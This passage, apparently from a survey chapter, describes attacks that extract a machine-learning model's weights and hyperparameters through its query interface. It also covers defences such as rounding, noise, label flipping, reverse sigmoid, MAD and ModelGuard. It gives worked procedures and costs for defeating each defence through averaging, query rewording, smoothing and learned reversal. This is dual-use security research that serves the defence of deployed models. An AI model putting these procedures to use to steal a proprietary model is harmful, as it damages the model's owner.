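| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 94.6 | 71.1 | 53.6 |
| Retina scans | 5 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 |

Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. A list of 200 scores shows which other birds a picture resembles, while a single label gives only the best match. Their explanation fits the two largest drops, but the copy of the ten-label classifier also lost 17.5 percentage points, so the number of labels can't fully explain the difference.

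A compromise is to return only the top label and its score. The attacker in *ES Attack* responded by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. Extraction accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.6% on the animals and vehicles but rose slightly on handwritten characters.

Labels alone can reveal a network's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave the first method for this whose number of queries and computing time both grow polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found an exception for units that are almost always active, because finding an input at which one switches off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers.

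In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) nevertheless extracted trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. Their copies gave the same label as the target for over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack recovers the weights but not the architecture, which the attacker must already know.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such results that limiting the precision of answers does not generally prevent this kind of extraction on its own. For now, these attacks mostly threaten small networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that the faster ones rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on relatively small or simple networks. They did not apply to that paper's own larger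 networks, which used 16-bit arithmetic.

### When the missing detail stays missing

Rounding a weight leaves an attacker with a range for λ, but a model usually has many weights, and they all depend on the same λ. For example, if a ridge model with λ = 1 has two unrelated inputs, the attacker can solve for λ from each weight separately, using λ = 23/w₁ − 14 and λ = 16/w₂ − 10. The true weights are about 1.533 and 1.455, and the platform rounds both to 1.5.

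The first weight now gives λ = 1.33 and the second gives 0.67. Wang and Gong's least-squares formula combines them into exactly 1, because one weight was rounded down and the other up by amounts that happen to cancel. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can also work out a range for λ. The first weight allows values from 0.84 to 1.86 and the second from 0.32 to 1.03, so the true value must lie between 0.84 and 1.03.

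Errors rarely cancel this neatly. If they are independent and matter about equally, averaging over 100 weights cuts the typical error to about a tenth. This makes rounding a weak defence for a secret that affects every number the owner releases. Rounding works better when the attacker has only one number, or when the secret is a distinction that rounding has removed, as with the two leaves at 0.87. The attacker can't distinguish those leaves using that score alone, but might with other information.

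Returning only labels hides the size of a model's weights, which is a clue to λ because a stronger penalty makes the weights smaller. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. An attacker who sees only labels therefore cannot tell whether a logistic regression without a constant term has weights 1 and 2 or 2 and 4. But an attacker who also has the training data can train a model for each likely value of λ and compare its labels with the target's. The labels then hide λ only among values that lead to nearly the same decisions.

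## Adding random noise, and why averaging removes it

Random noise changes the answer each time an attacker repeats a query, so every repeat gives the attacker a little more information. Repeating a query doesn't help against rounding, because the rounded answer stays the same. If the noise has a mean of zero, the attacker can remove most of it by averaging enough answers.

### The averaging calculation

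The standard deviation s measures the typical size of the noise, and its square is the variance. When random draws are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of n noisy answers has a variance of n·s². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of this:

s/√n

In the running example, the weight w is 1.533 and λ is 1. Suppose the platform adds fresh noise with s = 0.1 each time it releases the weight. An error in w causes an error about 9.8 times as large in λ, so averaging has this effect:

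| Releases | Typical error in w | Typical error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | about 0.01 |

The attacker needs 100 times as many releases for each extra digit of λ. An attacker who gets the weight by querying x = 1 pays $1 for 10,000 answers at Amazon's price. With a very large input, the attacker needs far fewer answers, but the owner can refuse such an input, as with rounding.

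Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, used averaging against services protected by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a random answer may reveal. A smaller "privacy budget" ε means more noise. For a linear model with d inputs, the attacker chooses d + 1 different queries, repeats them, averages the answers to each and solves for the weights.

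The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the noise in advance. The attack starts with two copies of each query and estimates a 95% confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true answer. It then doubles the number of copies until the interval is short enough. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack needs 2,048 copies to get an interval shorter than 0.01.

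### When the service flips labels

A service that returns only labels can add noise by sometimes giving the wrong one. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, proved a limit on how much this can cost an attacker when there are two labels. Suppose an attack needs q queries when every answer is true, and fails with probability at most δ. Let ρ be the highest probability of a wrong answer on any input. Proposition 1 states that if ρ is below one half, an attacker can succeed with probability at least 1 − 2δ using at most this many queries:

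8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/δ)

The attacker sends each of the q queries r times and keeps the more common label. For each query, the chance that this label is wrong is at most e^(−r·(1 − 2ρ)²/8). Setting r to 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ) makes this bound δ/q, so the chance of a wrong label on any of the q queries is at most δ. The original attack can also fail with probability at most δ, so the total chance of failure is at most 2δ.

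For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 8/0.04 = 200 and the logarithm is about 11.4. The attacker repeats each query about 2,280 times, for a total of about 2 million queries, or $205 at Amazon's price. If the service flips only one label in ten, the total falls to about 128,000 queries. Both totals are upper limits, and Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter, cuts them to a quarter.

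Real attacks can do much better. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a linear classifier with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits. The attack took 900 queries and cost $0.09 without noise, and took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65 with 40% of the labels flipped. In both cases, the copy's list of weights, scaled to length 1, was within 0.0001 of the target's.

The two figures come from different algorithms. The one for noisy labels splits the problem into many small ones and does not try to determine each label with near certainty, as majority voting does. It assumes that the attacker knows the flip probability. Even so, giving the wrong answer four times in ten raised the attacker's bill by less than four dollars, and would make the service useless to most customers.

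Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) also found that random flips offer little protection. They proved that, for a linear classifier with two labels, the attacker's error shrinks at the same rate with or without the flips, as long as the service flips fewer than half of its answers.

With more than two labels, an attacker can tolerate even more errors. If a service with ten labels is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, each wrong label appears about 7% of the time, so the most common answer is still correct. But Proposition 1 does not apply if the service is wrong at least half the time on some inputs. That can happen near a classifier's boundary when the service draws a new model for each query, a defence that Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested.

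### Storing the noisy answer

The simplest defence against averaging is to draw the noise once per query, store it and return the same noisy answer to every repeat, so a thousand identical queries give the attacker only one draw. The service can do the same without storing the noise by computing it from the query and a secret key.

TableBuilder, an online tool from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, lets people count census respondents and adds a small random whole number to each count. Queries that select the same people get the same noise, so repeating a query and averaging the answers doesn't remove it. In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Asghar and Kaafar (2019) removed the noise by averaging the answers to different queries with the same true answer.

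*Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes Diffix, another system for querying private databases, gives a simple example of such an attack. To count the people in a department, the attacker asks how many are aged 21 and how many are not, then adds the answers. Each repetition with a different age gives the same true total plus new noise.

Asghar and Kaafar tested their attack on artificial data protected by TableBuilder's algorithm. With noise between −2 and 2, they recovered the exact counts for a column with more than 107 different values, using 400 queries per value. They could also find the largest noise the system adds, with over 95% probability using 200 queries when that maximum was 5. An owner therefore should not rely on keeping the size of the noise secret.

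Diffix attaches a separate stored noise value to each condition in a query. In the example, the noise for the department is the same in every total, so averaging doesn't remove it. But *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) showed that an attacker could get fresh noise from Diffix by rewording a query without changing its meaning.

Rewording a query is even easier with a model that accepts numbers. An attacker can replace x = 1 with 1.001, 1.002 and so on, and get nearly the same true answer with different noise. The service can round inputs before it looks up the noise, so that near-duplicates get the same noise.

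The attacker can then query many different inputs. If the ridge model in the running example answers every whole number x from 1 to 100, each with its own stored noise of 0.1, a line fitted through the answers gives λ with a typical error of about 0.0017, which is more accurate than averaging 10,000 answers to x = 1 with fresh noise. If the service accepts only the hundred values from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the error stays at about 0.17. But a model with ten input variables, each limited to those hundred values, accepts 100¹⁰ different queries, so the attacker won't run out of new ones.

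Like rounding, stored noise protects a secret that affects only one answer, such as a single census count, better than it protects λ. It also works well for a weight in a downloadable file, because the owner can add the noise once and give all customers the same file. If each customer receives different noise, several of them can average their copies to reduce it. A single file can still reveal λ if it holds many weights.

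Asghar and Kaafar recommend increasing the noise with the number of queries. Yan and colleagues propose a monitor that estimates how much a user, or a group of users working together, has learned about the model, and adds more noise as that estimate grows. This can make the answers much less accurate for honest customers. For example, if the true answer to a query is 1.5, keeping the error of the average at 0.1 after 10,000 answers requires noise of about 10 in each answer.

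### Noise near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. Many extraction attacks concentrate their queries near this boundary, while most ordinary queries are further away. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) therefore flips labels only within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary.

Their standard, boundary differential privacy, compares any two queries in this zone. Let y₁ and y₂ be the true labels, and A(y₁) and A(y₂) the labels the service returns. The defence must satisfy:

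e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A(y₁), A(y₂)] ≤ e^ε

The fraction in the middle gives the odds that the true labels match, once the attacker has seen the returned ones. With ε = 0.01, the odds must lie between 0.99 and 1.01, so the two answers say almost nothing about whether the true labels match. To achieve this, the service returns the true label with probability

1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε)

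For ε = 0.01 this is about 53.5%, and for ε = 0.64 it is about 78%.

The service checks whether a query lies in the zone by moving each input up and down by Δ, one at a time, and seeing whether the label changes. With 113 inputs, this can take 226 extra runs of the model. The service stores each randomised answer and returns it if it receives the same query again.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defence on mushroom and income data, using logistic regression and a small neural network. With Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with the target near the boundary by up to 12%. Over 20,000 queries, more than 80% of answers stayed true in three of the four tests. Flipping labels uniformly over all inputs protected the boundary less well. When both defences produced copies with about the same overall agreement, agreement near the boundary was 5% to 7% lower with boundary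 noise.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that no number of queries can reveal the boundary more precisely than the width of the zone. But their definition covers only two answers at a time, and their proof assumes that the two true labels are equally likely to match or differ before the attacker sees the answers. An attacker who sends two nearly identical queries already knows that their true labels almost certainly match.

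Suppose a lender approves incomes above $40,000 and randomises answers within $1,000 of that figure. An attacker can send 2,000 incomes around $40,500, spaced a cent apart. Every query is new, so each gets its own random draw, and about 53.5% of the answers will be "approve". The majority answer will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts.

A faster method is to find the edges of the zone. The attacker picks an income and sends 20 near-duplicates at that income. If the answers differ, the income is in the zone. By repeatedly halving the range, the attacker can find both edges, $39,000 and $41,000, to within about a dollar using fewer than 600 queries. The boundary is halfway between them.

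Giving near-duplicate queries the same stored answer would make both attacks harder. Zheng and colleagues tested only an attack that searches along lines for the boundary, so their results give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker. Yan and colleagues report that the defence fails against their repeated-query attack, and attribute the failure to its fixed privacy budget.

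### Noise shared between answers

Averaging removes noise because independent errors cancel. If the service adds the same random amount to every answer, the errors never cancel. Wang and colleagues compare such defences when they distort honest users' answers equally, as measured by the average squared change in the answers. They measure a defence's protection by the error of the best copy an attacker can make of the target model that is hardest to copy.

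They prove that independent noise fades as the number of queries grows if the attacker uses k-nearest neighbours, a method that averages the answers to the most similar queries. A constant shift leaves this attacker with an error about as large as the change honest users see, and no other defence can do better against the same attacker by more than a constant factor.

They also study noise in which each draw resembles earlier ones. The correlation between the noise in answers k queries apart falls slowly, in proportion to k^(−γ). With γ = 0.2, averaging 10,000 answers reduces noise of 0.1 to roughly 0.04, compared with 0.001 for independent noise. If the service receives all the queries at once, it can give similar inputs similar noise. An attacker can weaken this defence by demanding each answer before sending the next query, because the service can then correlate the noise only by the order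 in which queries arrive.

In a simulation with 20 to 500 queries, an attacker tried to copy the curve (2x − 1)² by fitting polynomials. Independent noise hardly helped the model's owner. Noise with slowly fading correlation helped more, and a constant shift helped even more. Only a perturbation designed to counter polynomial fitting harmed the attacker more than it harmed honest users.

These guarantees concern the error in the copy's answers, and a defence can satisfy them without hiding λ. If the service adds 0.1 to every answer in the running example, an attacker who asks only about x = 1 gets 1.633 and calculates λ as 0.08 instead of 1. But an attacker who also asks about x = 2 gets 3.167, and subtracting the first answer gives the exact weight, 1.533, and so the exact λ. Wang and colleagues assume for most of their results that the attacker's queries are random, like those of honest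 users, so those results don't cover an attacker who picks inputs to cancel the noise.

### Noise on the inputs

The service can also change the input before the model sees it. Grana (2020), in *Perturbing Inputs to Prevent Model Stealing*, replaces each input x with

x + γ·(x + s·e)

where e is a fresh random draw with standard deviation 1, and the owner chooses γ and s. (This γ has nothing to do with the one for correlation.) A model that computes w·x then returns (1 + γ)·w·x plus noise. Averaging removes the noise but leaves the factor 1 + γ, so even unlimited queries give the wrong weight.

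In the running example, γ = −0.1 moves the attacker's estimate of w to 1.38 and of λ to 2.67, and gives honest customers predictions that are 10% too low. With γ = 0.1, the estimate of λ is −0.36, and the attacker would know from the negative value that something is wrong.

Grana shows that an attacker who knows s can undo the change. When γ is positive, the scatter in the answers has a standard deviation of w·γ·s. The attacker divides this by s to get w·γ, then subtracts that from the estimated weight, (1 + γ)·w, to get w. Grana suggests the owner would probably have to choose γ and s at random.

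Using one γ for every input also exposes λ to someone who has the training data. Take the earlier ridge model with two unrelated inputs, where λ = 23/w₁ − 14 and λ = 16/w₂ − 10. With γ = 0.1, the attacker finds weights of 1.687 and 1.6 instead of 1.533 and 1.455. λ = 1 is the only value for which both true weights would have been multiplied by the same factor, 1.1. The owner can prevent this by using a different γ for each input, which Grana's method allows.

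In a neural network, even input noise that averages to zero can change the average answer. The earlier ReLU unit computes 2·x − 3 and replaces negative results with zero, so its true output at x = 1.5 is 0. If the service randomly adds 0.1 to x or subtracts 0.1 from it, the output is 0.2 or 0, and the average is 0.1. An attacker who averages many answers gets a smoothed version of the network.

In *Neural Network Security*, Guiga and Roscoe add noise only to pixels that matter little to the network's decision. They tested this on LeNet, a small image classifier, against an attacker who already knew its architecture and all its weights except those in the last layer. The noise reduced agreement between the attacker's copy and the target from 77% to 34%, but it also changed the target's prediction for 18% of images. For a version of LeNet with batch normalisation, the noise changed fewer predictions,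 about 10%, but it also reduced agreement less, from 71% to 57%.

The attacker in this test sent random images. The noise may disturb these more than it would disturb real photographs, because the network classifies them with less confidence. Guiga and Roscoe left attacks with crafted images to later work.

### What noise does to hyperparameters

None of these guarantees covers hyperparameters. Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker already knows them, and Grana's results concern only weights. Wang and colleagues mention that their framework might be extended to protect hyperparameters. An owner who wants to hide a hyperparameter with noise therefore has to work out separately how the noise affects each attack.

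Independent noise would probably only slow down the attack by Oh and colleagues, which trains a metamodel to predict a network's design from its outputs on 100 images. Submitting each image 100 times and averaging the scores reduces noise of 0.1 to 0.01, and takes 10,000 queries. The attacker can also add similar noise when training the metamodel, so it learns to rely on patterns that survive the noise.

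Noise is much more effective against attacks that recover an architecture from kinks in a network's output. These attacks calculate f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2·f(x), which combines three noisy answers and doubles the noise in one of them. With independent noise of 0.1 on each answer, the result has noise of about 0.245. At the kink of the ReLU unit above, the true result is 2·δ. With a step δ of 0.1, averaging about 38 repeats reduces the noise to a fifth of the true result. With a step of 0.001, which an attacker may need when the kinks are close together, reaching the same ratio takes about 375,000 repeats, or more than a million queries for a single test.

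## Perturbations designed to mislead a copied model

Much of the random noise added to a model's answers cancels out over many answers. The owner can instead calculate the change to each answer that would most harm the training of a substitute model. This change is usually the same each time an attacker repeats a query, so averaging the repeats doesn't remove it.

A crafted perturbation can mislead a copied model while reducing the target's accuracy far less than random noise does. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, compared ways of keeping a substitute's accuracy below 70%. Random noise strong enough to do this cut the target's accuracy to 56.4%, while a crafted perturbation reduced it by about 1%.

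Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation by adding up the absolute changes in all the scores. If an answer changes from (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the distortion is 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.4. The maximum is 2, when all the probability moves to other labels.

### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replace each score y in an answer with

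α·(y − β·(s(γ·s⁻¹(y)) − 1/2))

Here s is the sigmoid function from logistic regression, 1/(1 + e^−z), and s⁻¹ is its inverse. The owner chooses β, which sets the size of the change, and γ, which sets its shape. The factor α rescales the scores so they add up to 1.

The formula lowers high scores and raises low ones. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the answer (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) becomes about (0.61, 0.195, 0.195). An honest customer still gets the right label, but can no longer see that the model was almost certain.

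An attacker who knows the formula can't simply run it backwards, because two different scores can give the same result. Before rescaling, 0.02 and 0.094 both become about 0.205. With K labels, the attacker may have to consider up to 2^K combinations of original scores for a single answer.

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on small photographs of animals and vehicles, against several attackers who knew about it. Without the defence, 19,200 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 82% of images. With it, an attacker who trained a network to reverse the perturbation got 22% agreement, and one who built the perturbation formula into the copy got 10%. But an attacker who ignored the scores and used only the top label got 78%. With undefended scores, an attacker would have needed 4,800 queries for that result, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries but did not stop the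 attack.

### Maximising angular deviation

At each step of a neural network's training, the gradient gives the direction to change the weights so that the network's answers move closer to the ones it is learning from. Orekondy and colleagues' defence, maximising angular deviation (MAD), looks for an answer that turns this direction as far as possible from the correct one. If y is the true answer and ỹ the returned one, it maximises

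‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

G lists, for each label, the direction to move the substitute's weights to raise the logarithm of that label's score. Gᵀy is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the label's score in the answer. Dividing this sum by its length leaves only its direction.

The service can't see the attacker's substitute, so it calculates G on a stand-in network. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best. For each query, the service considers the answers that give all the probability to one label and picks the answer with the widest angle. It then mixes as much of that answer into the true one as the distortion limit allows.

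Suppose the true answer is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and the third label gives the widest angle. With a distortion limit of 0.5, the service returns about (0.59, 0.11, 0.30). With a limit of 1, it returns about (0.38, 0.07, 0.55), which changes the top label. An owner can forbid such changes, but Orekondy and colleagues found that an attacker could then recover almost all the accuracy the defence had removed by training only on the top labels. When the defence could change the top label, the same attacker still lost nine percentage points of accuracy.

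On a classifier of 200 bird species, MAD reduced the substitute's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's by 2%. But it often changed the direction of the substitute's training steps only modestly. In a test with small photographs, at a setting that kept the target's accuracy within 10% of its original value, the average change was 24.9°, even though the service used the attacker's exact weights. A step at that angle still makes about 91% of the progress of a correct one, so the substitute still learns, but more slowly.

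*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced MAD's search over single-label answers with an algorithm that provably finds the best solution to the related problem of minimising the inner product of the two gradients.

### Adaptive misinformation

Defences that perturb every answer must keep the changes mild for honest customers, and *D-ADD* (2025) points out that this limits their protection. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed giving misleading answers only to suspicious queries. For example, an attacker who lacks the owner's data may send pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds. The classifier tends to be less confident about such pictures, especially if the owner has trained it to be unsure about unrelated images.

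Their defence compares the highest score, y_max, with a threshold τ and returns

(1 − α)·f(x) + α·g(x), where α = 1/(1 + e^(ν·(y_max − τ)))

The true answer is f(x), and g(x) comes from a second model that the owner has trained to be wrong. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the formula almost a switch. If τ is 0.7, the answer to a query with a highest score of 0.71 contains less than 0.01% misinformation, and the answer to one with 0.69 contains more than 99.99%.

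On photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the substitute was 14.3% accurate under this defence and 63.6% accurate under MAD, while the target was about 91% accurate in both cases. But honest customers also send unusual inputs, so a doctor who submits a scan of a rare condition could receive a deliberately wrong answer. This rules the method out for many services.

The method also assumes that attackers send unfamiliar data. *MISLEADER* (2025) calls this assumption increasingly unreliable, partly because modern models train on such diverse data. An attacker may also guess from an answer's confidence whether it is true. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two models so that their confidence looks the same, and argue that the attacker would need many more queries anyway, because few would get true answers.

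### Recovering the original answers

In a smoothing attack, the attacker sends several altered copies of an image, such as cropped or mirrored versions, and averages the answers. A mirrored photo of a bird still shows the same species, so the true answers should be similar, while the perturbations may differ and partly cancel out. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use, but sending three copies of each image triples the number of queries.

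*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that learns to undo the defence. The attacker trains their own classifiers, called shadow models. Since the attacker can see the shadow models' clean answers, they can apply various defences and collect pairs of clean and perturbed answers. They use these pairs to train classifiers that identify the target's defence, and a generator that turns perturbed answers back into clean ones.

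*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two stages. The attack improved the accuracy of substitute models by up to 82.42% across five datasets and four defences, and gave promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) introduced a third attack in *ModelGuard*. The attacker averages the clean answers that could have produced the answer they see, weighting each by how likely it is. This average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In the reverse sigmoid example, an attacker who sees 0.205 and considers 0.02 and 0.094 equally likely would guess 0.057.

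A perfect version of this attack would need a table pairing every possible clean answer with its perturbed form, which is infeasible with hundreds of labels. The partial Bayes attack uses a table of a million pairs instead. Tang and colleagues built it by generating 20 random variations of each of the target's 50,000 clean answers and applying the defence to them. A real attacker doesn't have those clean answers. Tang and colleagues point out that their attacker isn't told which answer belongs to which image, but having the answers is still a considerable advantage.

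### The ModelGuard experiment

Tang and colleagues used these attacks to compare defences on four image classifiers. One was a ResNet-50 network with an accuracy of 85.7% on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object. The attacker sent it 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained a substitute with the same architecture. Attacks that started with 1,000 photographs and generated the rest did worse in every case.

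The researchers set a distortion limit of 1 and required the top label to stay the same. They could not impose these limits on adaptive misinformation, which lowered the target's accuracy to 84.2%. They also could not control the distortion from rounding or label-only answers. The table gives the substitute's accuracy on Caltech256, in percent. A naive attacker trains the substitute on the answers as received, and the best attack is the one that produced the most accurate substitute among all those tested, including smoothing.

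| Defence | Naive | D-DAE | Partial Bayes | Best attack | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9 | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 1.0 |
| MAD | 66.2 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 2.0 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5 | 75.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 1.0 |
| Label only | 72.5 | 73.2 | 68.3 | 75.8 | 2.0 |
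| ModelGuard-W | 56.0 | 51.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 1.0 |

MAD reduced the naive attacker's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points, but the best attack recovered nearly all the loss. The same happened with ModelGuard-W, one of Tang and colleagues' own two defences. It calculates the most damaging answer within the limits, assuming the attacker will train on that answer unchanged. An owner who tested only the naive attack would have chosen ModelGuard-W and had very little protection against the partial Bayes attack.

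The 82.8% for adaptive misinformation is somewhat suspect. When this defence returns misinformation, the answer contains almost no trace of the true one, so the partial Bayes attack probably owes much of its success to the true answers used to build its table. D-DAE, which had no access to true answers, reached only 77.4%. It did reach over 80% against both MAD and reverse sigmoid, so the evidence against those two defences doesn't depend on the table.

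Smoothing was the best attack on label-only answers, at 75.8%. The same attack should work equally well against any defence that keeps the top label, including ModelGuard-S, because the attacker can throw away the scores and smooth the labels. The 75.2% in the table therefore doesn't show that ModelGuard-S is safer than returning only labels. Its advantage is that it also gives customers approximate scores.

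Some customers can use the model's scores, for instance, to spot inputs unlike its training data. With a distortion limit of 0.75 or less, a detector based on the highest score ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time. When the model returned only labels, the detector did no better than chance.

The gap between defences was larger for CUB200, a collection of 200 bird species. The best attack reached 71.3% without a defence, between 71.2% and 71.6% against the three older crafted defences, 55.6% against ModelGuard-S and 53.3% against label-only answers. For CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels, it reached 87.9% without a defence, between 86.6% and 87.2% against the older defences, 85.4% against ModelGuard-S and 86.2% against label-only answers. With so few labels, an attacker loses little by ignoring the scores, so no defence that keeps the top label can do much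 to prevent copying.

### How ModelGuard-S groups answers

ModelGuard-S maps many different clean answers to the same reply, a technique called quantisation. Rounding does this too, but it rounds each score separately and leaves far more distinct replies. ModelGuard-S keeps an ordered list of reference answers for each top label. For each query, the service returns the first reference within the distortion limit of the clean answer. If there is none, it adds the clean answer to the end of the list and returns it unchanged.

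Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the first query has the clean answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The list is empty, so this answer becomes the first reference. The second query's answer, (0.45, 0.15, 0.4), is 0.6 away from the first reference, so it becomes the second reference. The third query's answer, (0.55, 0.15, 0.3), is 0.4 from the first reference and 0.2 from the second. The service returns the first reference, although the second is closer.

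The order keeps the replies consistent. If the service always returned the nearest reference, the third query would get one reply before the second reference existed and a different one afterwards. An attacker who repeated the query would learn that its true answer lay between the two. Because new references always go after old ones, the same clean answer always gets the same reply.

Tang and colleagues measured this leak by sending 50,000 queries twice to a version that used the nearest reference. On Caltech256, 2,335 replies (less than 5%) changed. For these, averaging the two replies reduced the typical distance from the true answer from 0.300 to 0.193, but they considered the changed replies too few to affect the substitute's accuracy noticeably.

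They also prove a limit on how well any attacker can recover the clean answers. For N queries and C labels, the expected squared error is at least

(N·C/(2πe)) · exp(2·h/(N·C))

Here h is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the clean answers after seeing the replies. For a single score that is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width 0.1, h is log(0.1). The bound then gives a squared error of at least 0.01/17.08, or a typical error of about 0.024. The best possible guess, the middle of the range, has a typical error of 0.029. Doubling the width doubles both typical errors.

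The bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it applies only to the recovery of answers, not to the accuracy of a substitute model. Tang and colleagues didn't calculate h for their classifiers. Instead, they varied the number of references and found that with more references, the attacker could recover the answers more precisely and train a better copy.

### Query unlearning and later tests

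*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines perturbation with monitoring. The service tracks how much of each label's typical range a user's queries have covered. When coverage passes a threshold, it starts returning answers designed to make the substitute model unlearn what it has learned.

To reverse the substitute's training update, the service estimates the substitute's current answer by averaging the answers of several shadow models, then doubles this estimate and subtracts the true answer. If the true score is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.6, it returns 2·0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3. Training on the true score would push the substitute's score up by an amount proportional to 0.3, while training on the false score pushes it down by the same amount. When the formula gives an impossible score, such as a negative one, the service returns the valid answer closest to it in direction.

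In its developers' experiments, QUEEN outperformed earlier defences and reduced accuracy relatively little. But attackers who share their answers can spread their queries over several accounts. Tang and colleagues note this weakness in monitoring generally. An honest customer who sends many varied queries could also cross the threshold and start receiving wrong labels.

Later work has used the recovery attacks against watermarks, which also alter a model's answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarking methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier. When a naive attacker copied the model, the four older watermarks appeared in the copy in 40% to 62% of trials. Smoothing, the simplest recovery method, had the largest effect, reducing this to between 2% and 16%. The partial Bayes attack lowered it by at most two percentage points.

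D-DAE sometimes backfired. It reduced the substitute's accuracy from 83.2% to 61.1% against Xu and colleagues' own watermark, and did worse than the naive attack against ModelGuard-W. An owner should therefore test both simple and elaborate attacks, and judge the defence by the most effective one.

### What carries over to hyperparameters

All these experiments measured how well an attacker copied a model's behaviour or, for watermarks, how well a secret behaviour carried over to the copy. None tested whether an attacker could recover λ, the algorithm or the architecture, and in ModelGuard's experiments the attacker knew the architecture from the start.

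Tang and colleagues prove that if a substitute has the target's architecture but gives different answers, its weights must differ from the target's by at least an amount that depends on how sharply the training error can curve. Misleading answers can therefore force errors in the substitute's weights. But these errors can cancel, as in the earlier example with two rounded weights, so they don't guarantee an error in λ.

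Crafted perturbations also target attackers who train a substitute, whereas Wang and Gong's attack solves equations. Consider a logistic regression protected by reverse sigmoid with β = 1 and γ = 0.2. A reply of 0.58 means the true score is either about 0.6 or above 0.99999. An attacker who sends inputs near the decision boundary can rule out the second possibility and calculate the true score. With enough such scores, the attacker can calculate the weights, and then λ if they have the training data. An attacker who doesn't know β and γ could treat them as two more unknowns and send a few extra queries.

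ModelGuard-S has a different weakness. Whenever it adds a reference, it returns the exact clean answer. If the attacker is the service's first user, every reply they haven't seen before is exact. With two labels and a distortion limit of 0.1, the lists can hold up to 20 references in total, while an attacker needs only ten exact scores to recover a logistic regression with ten weights. At the experiment's limit of 1, there would be only one reference per label. An owner who wants a tighter limit could fill the lists with their own data before opening the service, so that few customer queries add a reference.

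As with random noise, an attacker can train Oh and colleagues' metamodel, which predicts a network's design from its outputs, on outputs altered by the same defence. Oh and colleagues also detected max pooling from a single top label, which a defence that never changes the top label can't prevent.

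## Answering each query with a randomly chosen model

An owner can also train several accurate models and randomly choose one to answer each query. Customers lose little accuracy, but the attacker gets a mixture of answers that may not fit any single model.

### Random choice against evasion

Random switching between models was first proposed as a way to stop people from evading a filter, and later became a defence against copying. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) treated filtering as a game between the filter's owner and an adversary such as a spammer.

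In their example, the adversary gains 5 when a message gets through. Changing the message enough to pass filter A costs 3, and changing it enough to pass both A and the stricter filter B costs 6. An adversary who knows the owner is using A makes the smaller change and earns 5 − 3 = 2. If the owner tosses a coin to choose the filter, the smaller change works only when the coin picks A, so its expected profit is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The larger change always works but loses 1. The adversary therefore does best to leave the message alone.

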